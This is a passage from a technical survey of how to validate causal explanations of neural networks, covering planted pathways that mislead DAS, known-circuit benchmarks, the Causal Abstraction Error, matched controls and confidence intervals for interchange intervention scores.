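| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
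| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways follow partly from how Liu and Chen defined the label, which was by switching units off. A silent unit's natural range is exactly 0, so clamping the unit to that range is nearly the same as switching it off. Liu and Chen describe the visible-pathway families as sanity checks and the in-range family as the informative test.

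An example from Grant and colleagues shows why in-range pathways are harder to detect. A network computes y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every ordinary input. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives −1. Copying only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1, the source's answer. Each of these numbers occurs in ordinary runs, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing. Only the combination of 1 and 3 is new. (Grant and colleagues doubt that such exact cancellation is common in practice.)

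The last column of the table shows results for a method meant to detect unusual combinations. Before clamping, the method moves each layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer. This helped considerably in both Pythia models and on verbs in Qwen, but the scores on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen stayed close to chance. The Qwen pronoun result is uncertain because only six of the 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

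Results for individual configurations also varied a lot. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 run on a different graphics processor with the same code and seed, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of one measure changed by 0.21. The averages over many configurations are more reliable than any single run.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

A learned intervention such as DAS should be more prone to this problem than whole-state patching, because it is trained only to produce the predicted answer. Liu and Chen tested this by training a single DAS direction on models that already contained the pathways. The table shows the share of the direction's successes that were pathway-dominated.

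| Model | Pronouns, visible pathways | Pronouns, in-range pathways | Verbs, visible pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% |

On pronouns, 81% to 100% of the successes got most of their margin from a visible planted pathway. A researcher who saw only the scores would have credited the model's own mechanism. On verbs, where the natural signal is strong, DAS in GPT-2 mostly ignored the pathways, so the result depends on which route is easier to use. These results show that nothing in DAS's training steers it away from a shortcut, but the percentages don't estimate how often it goes wrong in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen chose how strongly each pathway affected the logits.

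Liu and Chen then made the genuine signal harder for DAS to use. In restricted DAS, the learned direction had to be orthogonal to the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most, and to the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If these excluded directions contain the whole genuine signal, any remaining success must come from another source. With visible pathways on the pronoun task, restricted DAS in GPT-2 still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples, and every success was pathway-dominated. On verbs in the Pythia models, it succeeded on 16% to 24%, but only 20% to 51% of those successes were pathway-dominated, so the models' own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions there.

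Liu and Chen made ordinary DAS rely on the pathways much less often by penalizing later MLP activations that lie far from natural ones with the intended answer. In GPT-2, the only model on which they tested the penalty, the pathway-dominated share of successes on pronouns with visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This suggests that DAS can find the model's own mechanism when the shortcut is penalized. The penalty helped restricted DAS much less. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with it, and at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

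### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen also used HPC to look for hidden pathways that nobody had planted. They ran it on the four unmodified models, adding the indirect object task for three of them, and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that activity outside the natural range supplied more than a typical margin. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task scored above 1.

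Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples on average, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The simplest explanation is that the model spreads the genuine signal over more directions than the experiment excluded.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On verbs, 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS scored above 1 with one variable direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, about 30% each time. On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases occurred at the last token after layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because nobody can switch off a suspected pathway in an unmodified model to check. Clamping can also exaggerate the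 dependence if later layers react to the clamping. The cases are also rarer than 30% may suggest, because restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of examples.

Liu and Chen tested what the threshold can detect by applying it to the models with planted pathways. It flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways, and 0.3% for in-range pathways on pronouns in Pythia-6.9B. At that last rate, if 300 of the 2,232 successes had worked through such a pathway, we would expect the threshold to flag about one.

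The low figures for unmodified models are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that drive single MLP neurons out of their range, but almost no evidence against pathways that use unusual combinations of activations. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. In the two largest models, it checked only every second MLP layer.

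### Networks trained to have a known circuit

A planted pathway tests whether a researcher can detect one false route, but we still don't know the rest of the model's mechanism. To score a complete role graph, we need a network whose whole circuit is known. The tool Tracr can compile one from a program, but most of its weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on it may fail on an ordinary trained network.

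Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from compiled programs and one is a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each role to a part of the network and trains the network to give the role graph's answer when activations are swapped between inputs. This amounts to training on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but a perfect score may not guarantee the right circuit.

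Interchange intervention training doesn't ensure that parts of the network with no assigned role have no effect on the output, because it never swaps those parts. Suppose the role graph says that part A computes 3x + 2 and that parts B and C have no role. The trained network's output is A + B − C, where A = 3x + 2 and B and C both equal x. On ordinary inputs, B and C cancel. If the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 4, swapping A changes the output from 5 to 14, as the role graph predicts. But swapping B alone changes the output from 5 to 8, even though B has no role in the graph. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in practice in networks trained with this method, where some parts outside the intended circuit had a large effect on the output.

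Their stricter version also swaps parts without a role and penalizes any change in the output. A second score, strict IIA, measures the share of these swaps that leave the output unchanged. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both scores reached 100%. Parts outside the circuit then had much smaller effects than under the original method, although these parts could still contribute a constant.

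Gupta and colleagues also used the networks, whose circuits are known, to compare methods that search for circuits. ACDC was clearly better than a rival that trains a mask over the network's nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), an advantage that had been unclear in ACDC's original evaluation. A faster method that estimates the effect of each edge from gradients did poorly, but a refined version was a strong competitor to ACDC. When the researchers removed the parts that ACDC had rejected, the strictly trained networks behaved more like ordinary trained networks than compiled ones did. But each strictly trained network performs only one task, so these networks can't be used to test how well the methods work on a network that uses the same neurons for many purposes.

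### Explanations of simulated systems

The same gap in IIA appears outside neural networks. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a compiled transformer and the 6502 microprocessor. For each system, they wrote the correct explanation and the map connecting it to the simulation, then made versions that were wrong in known ways. They tested more than thirty scores on these pairs.

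Scores based on matching outputs, statistical similarity or decodable information could not reliably separate right explanations from wrong ones. Scores based on interventions did best, but IIA was among the weaker of them. In six more experiments, each with a subtle fault built into the explanation, IIA detected only two, partly because it checks only the final answer.

Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One version works as follows:

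1. Choose one or more roles at random and give them random values.
2. Put the corresponding parts of the system into a state that the map translates into those values.
3. In some trials, also overwrite parts without a role with noise.
4. Run the system and the role graph, and measure how far the translated state of the system differs from the role values.
5. Average the difference over many trials.

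This combines the strengths of interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, so it would expose both faulty hypotheses about the four-part addition network described earlier. But a high CAE doesn't by itself mean that any of the stated roles is wrong, because one of those hypotheses was right about the carry and only left out the other parts.

CAE detected all six faults. Without step 3, it missed one fault caused by a hidden confounder and another in which a variable outside the explanation influenced the result. These two experiments provide most of the evidence for step 3, because only two of the ten main systems have any parts without a role, and step 3 has nothing to change in the other eight.

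The noise in step 3 can also put a system into states that it never reaches on its own, the problem that Grant and colleagues describe. In one of the six experiments, this raised the error of the correct explanation and made the faulty one harder to distinguish from it. CAE also takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still make a map complicated enough to pass, as in the proof by Sutter and colleagues.

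About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations, but rare errors took more. In one experiment, a compiled transformer ranked the tokens in a list, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest. This happened less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed rose in proportion to the list's length. If an error shows up in 1% of swaps, a test needs about 300 random swaps to have a 95% chance of finding it. A test with 200 swaps would miss it about 13% of the time.

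## Controls, reference effects and statistical checks

An ordinary trained model has no planted pathway to switch off, so researchers must judge a score by comparing it with other scores. For a learned direction, the obvious comparison is whole-state patching at the same site, because it copies everything the network computes there and requires no training.

### When a part does more than the whole

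In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out that in published results, copying only part of the activation often changes the answer more than whole-state patching, although one might expect patching the whole state to have at least as large an effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

Copying one activation from the source can change the output more than copying both. Suppose later layers compute 3h₁ − 2h₂, and both activations are 1 higher on the source than on the base. Copying h₁ alone raises the output by 3, but copying both raises it by only 1, because copying h₂ lowers it by 2.

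Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for directions in general. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between source and base, and let w record how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, which means ignoring any curvature in the later layers, moving the activation by v changes the output by w·v. Split the space into two sets of directions, P and Q, at right angles to each other. A swap along P moves the activation by PPᵀΔ and a swap along Q moves it by QQᵀΔ. These two movements add up to Δ, so

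w·PPᵀΔ + w·QQᵀΔ = w·Δ.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the effect of one part is larger than the effect of the whole exactly when the other parts have a negative combined effect.

This negative effect need not come from a separate mechanism. For example, the three-unit network that copies its input has output 2h₂ + h₃. Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4, and so does patching the whole state. But swapping along the direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) raises it by 8.3, and swapping everything except that direction lowers it by 4.3. Nothing in this network lowers the output when the input rises. The unit h₂ is 0 on every ordinary input, but the first swap raises it and the second lowers it by the same amount.

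For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that one direction can have, divided by the effect of the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between Δ and w, provided that the whole has a positive effect. In the three-unit network, θ is about 72° and the ratio is 2.1. Only if the two point the same way, so that θ is 0, can no direction beat the whole.

### The training objective chooses the excess

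If the task is to output a number, DAS training doesn't favour a direction that gives 9.3 instead of the correct answer, 5. But most tests on language models measure whether the model gives one token a higher logit than another. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the target token's logit rises further above the other's, so training favours directions with inflated effects.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first worked on the last residual stream vector before the logits. Copying that whole vector must reproduce the source's output, so the reference is known exactly. They then trained one direction per task from the same starting points, changing only the objective. The table gives the typical effect as a multiple of the effect of whole-state patching.

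| Training objective | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Make the source's answer more probable (cross-entropy) | 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
| Match the effect of whole-state patching (squared error) | Within 3% of 1 |
| Match the source run's probabilities for all next tokens | 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |

With cross-entropy, the learned direction beat the whole activation in 1,096 of the 1,124 model-task combinations where some direction clearly could. This is unsurprising, since the direction was trained towards the target. The comparison also shows that the same activations contain directions with very different effects, and that the training objective determines which of them a researcher reports.

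In the middle of a network, whole-state patching at one token usually produces only part of the total change, so its effect has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six small models and found that DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film from the text "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Copying the whole activation at "cherished" after layer 10 produces about 10% of the change from replacing the entire text, while copying only the direction DAS learned produces 86%. Most of the direction's effect disappears if all later attention patterns are kept as they were on the base input. The direction apparently works by making the last token attend more to the verb.

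Across all these sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. Changing the objective to a squared error also helped here, but only when the target was the site's own whole-state effect, which brought the result close to that of whole-state patching. With the total change as the target, the result still overshot whole-state patching.

### Reporting a learned effect

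Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports such an effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Since a site may matter only in combination with another, also measure what it adds when patched together with one other part of the text at the same layer, and use whichever figure is larger on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
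3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise freezing attention in every case. For the verb in the film review, the ratio in step 2 is about 8.5. Step 3 applied at 4,300 of the sites, but the learned effects there were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total change.

The larger effects could still be the more accurate description if a site holds two pieces of information with opposite effects, since +3 and −2 would then describe the network better than their total of +1. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for one such case in CausalGym's tasks on subject and verb agreement. The source sentence in these tasks often changes the noun as well as its number, and the new noun might have counteracted the effect of number. Pairs that changed only the number gave almost the same excess, and changing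 only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the source of an opposing effect, but other sources remain possible. Wu and colleagues, who defended directions of this kind against Makelov and colleagues, would regard them as part of the network's causal structure, and Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their measurement cannot settle that question.

The reference is also suitable only for tests in which the predicted answer is the source's answer. In the carry example, the two differ, so swapping a direction may score higher than swapping the whole activation simply because it correctly doesn't transfer the source's tens sum.

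A ratio of 1 also does not prove that a direction carries the role. In the three-unit network, for example, the mixture of h₁ and h₂ has exactly the same effect as the whole. The first-order theory is also less accurate in the middle of a network. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites there, and the excess came mostly through attention. The experiments in the middle of the network covered only single directions, at the last token of each part of the text.

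### Matched controls

Whole-state patching shows what the network does at a site, but not what the same search would have found if no role existed. Researchers therefore need a control that matches the original test in everything except the property they claim.

| Control | What to suspect if it scores as well as the real test |
|---|---|
| Random directions or heads of the same number and size | Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect |
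| The same search with shuffled role labels | The search can fit roles that don't exist |
| The same intervention on a task without the role | The part matters to the model in general |
| The same search on an untrained network | The search produces the effect, not what the network has learned |

These controls test different things. In the Alpaca study, random rotations showed that an arbitrary swap was not enough to produce the effect, but only the LLaMA model with random weights showed how much the search could contribute. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to give the carry the wrong value, which served much the same purpose as shuffling labels.

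CausalGym includes a control with arbitrary labels and subtracts its score from the original score, which removes most of DAS's advantage. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the ratio of DAS to whole-state patching ranges from 0.52 to 1.70 across nine model sizes and exceeds 1 only for the two smallest models.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) show that matching the size of an intervention requires some care in image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba blocks, which read an image patch by patch while updating a running state. Kousar and Zia replaced one block's output with its mean and measured the drop in accuracy on 50,000 images. They then added a change of the same length at the same place, but shuffled its coordinates so that it was unrelated to what the block computed.

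In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by nearly the same amount. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat any difference within 0.10 points as equivalent, so this is stronger evidence of equivalence than a failure to find a difference would be. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its shuffled version, so the control can detect the loss of information.

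MambaVision's blocks do have an effect. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together, far more than shuffled changes of the same size. The blocks seem to compensate for one another when one is removed, like the backup name movers in GPT-2.

### What the controls changed in one study of attention heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, added several checks to a common experiment. GPT-2 small reads four words and then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero in turn, picked the five heads with the largest effect on 100 examples, and measured their effect on another 100. Each check affected the conclusion:

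- **The place of the intervention.** An existing implementation zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output, after a matrix had already mixed the heads together. Huang zeroed each head before the mixing. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of top five heads had no head in common.
- **The measure.** The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so a head could matter a good deal without changing many answers. On additions it got 0%, so accuracy could not fall at all. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer.
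- **Random heads.** Removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which divides the probability by 1.5. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.
- **A second task.** The five heads affected copying more than addition, by 0.139. Random heads reached this difference fairly often (p = 0.078). With 500 examples, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

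The heads clearly matter for copying, and their effect held on examples that weren't used to select them. But the experiment gives little reason to think that copying is their specific role in GPT-2. Three of the five are in the first layer, where an induction head could not work because it needs information from an earlier layer. Huang does not claim to know what they compute.

Addition is also a weak comparison task because GPT-2 small cannot do it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference between the tasks was larger than the difference produced by random heads (p = 0.001). Huang did not repeat the study with mean or resampled activations in place of zeros, so the effects may partly reflect zero being an unnatural value.

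### What 200 pairs can establish

A score also needs an interval. If 180 of 200 independent pairs give the predicted answer, IIA is 90%, and the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.9 ± 1.96 · √(0.9 · 0.1 / 200) = 0.9 ± 0.042.

The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses a more cautious formula that holds for any score between 0 and 1, even in small samples:

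half-width = √(log(2/δ) / 2n).

With n = 200 pairs and an error rate δ of 5%, this gives 9.6 percentage points, or an interval from 80.4% to 99.6%.

Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If a researcher builds 200 pairs from 20 sentences, one odd sentence affects many pairs, and the real uncertainty is greater than calculated. Tanyel and Ayvaz account for one such dependence by keeping each pair together with its reversed version when they resample their data.

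The interval also applies only to the kind of swap tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* illustrates this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits and a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of cases when the experiment swapped each of these units with a probability of 10%, but in 68.9% when the probability was 50%, and testing more pairs would not remove this difference.

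### Picking the best of many sites

Suppose a researcher tests 100 sites on 200 pairs each, and the true IIA is 50% at every site. Each measured score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best one will be about 59% on average. If the researcher reports only that score, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of 52% to 66%, it will look like a small but real effect.

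A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of sites. With 100 sites, the half-width of the cautious interval grows from 9.6 to 14.4 points. Scoring the chosen site on new pairs, as Huang did with heads, also removes the selection bias.

Accounting for the choice of layer can change how a published result looks. One study reported that a single direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B achieved 109.8% of the effect of whole-state patching at its best layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but their interval, which accounts for this choice, runs from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because the interval includes values below 100%, the direction may not have a larger effect than whole-state patching.

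### Looking at the results as they come in

Researchers often check a score after 50 pairs, then after 100, and stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this, because each check is another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks on normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which provides an interval after every pair. With at least 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher may stop at any time and for any reason. The simplest version divides the 5% error rate among all possible sample sizes, giving the nth interval a share proportional to 1/n². After 200 pairs, its interval has a half-width of 19 points, compared with 9.6 for the single interval.

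A second version uses betting. To test whether the true IIA could be 50%, we can imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that it is higher. For example, each correct prediction might multiply the gambler's money by 1.25 and each wrong one by 0.75. If the true IIA is 50%, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. We can therefore reject 50% as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars, which takes 14 predictions if all are correct. Repeating this for every possible IIA leaves an interval of values that we cannot yet reject. The actual method adjusts its bets as results arrive, so it needs fewer runs when the scores vary little.

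The experiments include circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect object task. Each circuit was scored by restoring its activations in a corrupted prompt and measuring what share of the normal gap between the two names' logits returned. All the circuits recovered 96% to 97% of the gap. After 2,000 prompts, the half-width was 7 percentage points for the simple sequence and about half a point for the betting version. For the largest circuit, the betting version established a recovery of at least 95% after 357 prompts, while the simple one had not done so after 2,000.

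With this method, researchers can also oversample swaps they expect to fail. They mix these into the normal sample and give each result less weight the more they have oversampled its kind, so the average still refers to the original population. Oversampling tended to increase the number of runs needed to establish a high score. In one comparison, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 3,800 runs, against 1,217 for ordinary random sampling.

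A narrow interval doesn't show that the score measures the right thing, since a parasite feature can have a high IIA that is also precisely known. The recovery score in these experiments is also capped at 100%, so it would hide the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe.

### Finding the inputs on which a role graph works

An IIA of 78% might mean that a role graph is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right about some inputs and wrong about others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

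1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site for the role with whole-state patching, DAS or a similar method.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input, and connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted answer. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

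The search in step 3 is approximate, because finding the largest fully connected group can take far too long. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected. Step 4 matters because step 3 selects inputs on which the hypothesis succeeds, so a high score within the group is partly due to that selection.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 small had learned to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are each true or false depending on whether certain tokens match. Li and colleagues began with the deliberately crude hypothesis that a site in layer 7 holds the final answer. This hypothesis had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups according to whether "a and b" was true. When "a and b" is false, the final answer is c, so a site that holds only c would appear to hold the answer.

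The 78% fits this reading. A site that holds only c gives the wrong result when c is false in the source and "a and b" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. If a, b and c are independently true half the time, this happens in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 19%, of swaps, so the expected IIA is 81%. Li and colleagues added "a and b" as a separate role, applied the procedure again at an earlier site, and found the variable a there. They conclude that the model does not use the equivalent formula "(a or c) and (b or c)".

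In the group where "a and b" is true, however, the final answer is always true, so a swap that does nothing passes every time. The same problem affects their experiment on the languages of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. A learned subspace for language had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues take these groups as a sign that the subspace separates only a few major languages, but when both cities have the same language, the predicted answer doesn't change.

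The second experiment avoids this difficulty. Gemma-2-2B received ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about them, such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the successful group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Choosing new prompts by that rule gave an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features of the model's activations raised this to 98%. Earlier researchers had noticed by hand that the position hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, and the procedure identified the same failure without using their finding.

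### Different role graphs for different inputs

Once we know where a role graph fails, we can try another one there. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At layer 7, no informative role graph described the network well. Some swaps suggested that the network had already added two of the numbers, x and y, and others that it still held the numbers separately.

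They therefore assigned different inputs to different role graphs. Inputs that fit no other graph go to a trivial graph whose only role is the finished total. This graph scored 100% at every layer, but it doesn't show how the network reaches the total. They define the strength of the hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to a more informative graph. If 400 of the 1,000 possible inputs go to "x + y first", 300 to "z is still separate" and 300 to the trivial graph, the strength is 70%.

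To assign inputs to role graphs, Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum IIA. For each role graph, they rank the inputs by how well swaps with other inputs work, then add them to a group one by one while the group's IIA stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its role graph and repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

Combinations of graphs covered more inputs than single graphs when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. In a second task, the model evaluated expressions such as "not (not true and false)". With a required IIA of 100%, single graphs covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, every graph covered all the inputs, alone or in combination, so an average IIA of 80% gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations to another on this task.

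A combination of role graphs has more ways to fit than a single graph, so some of its improvement in fit is automatic. The procedure also checks only swaps between inputs in the same group, and it produces a list of inputs rather than a rule for assigning them. If the inputs assigned to "x + y first" have nothing else in common, the list may reflect accidents of the search. A classifier like the one Li and colleagues use could test this by predicting which role graph will work for inputs left out of the search.
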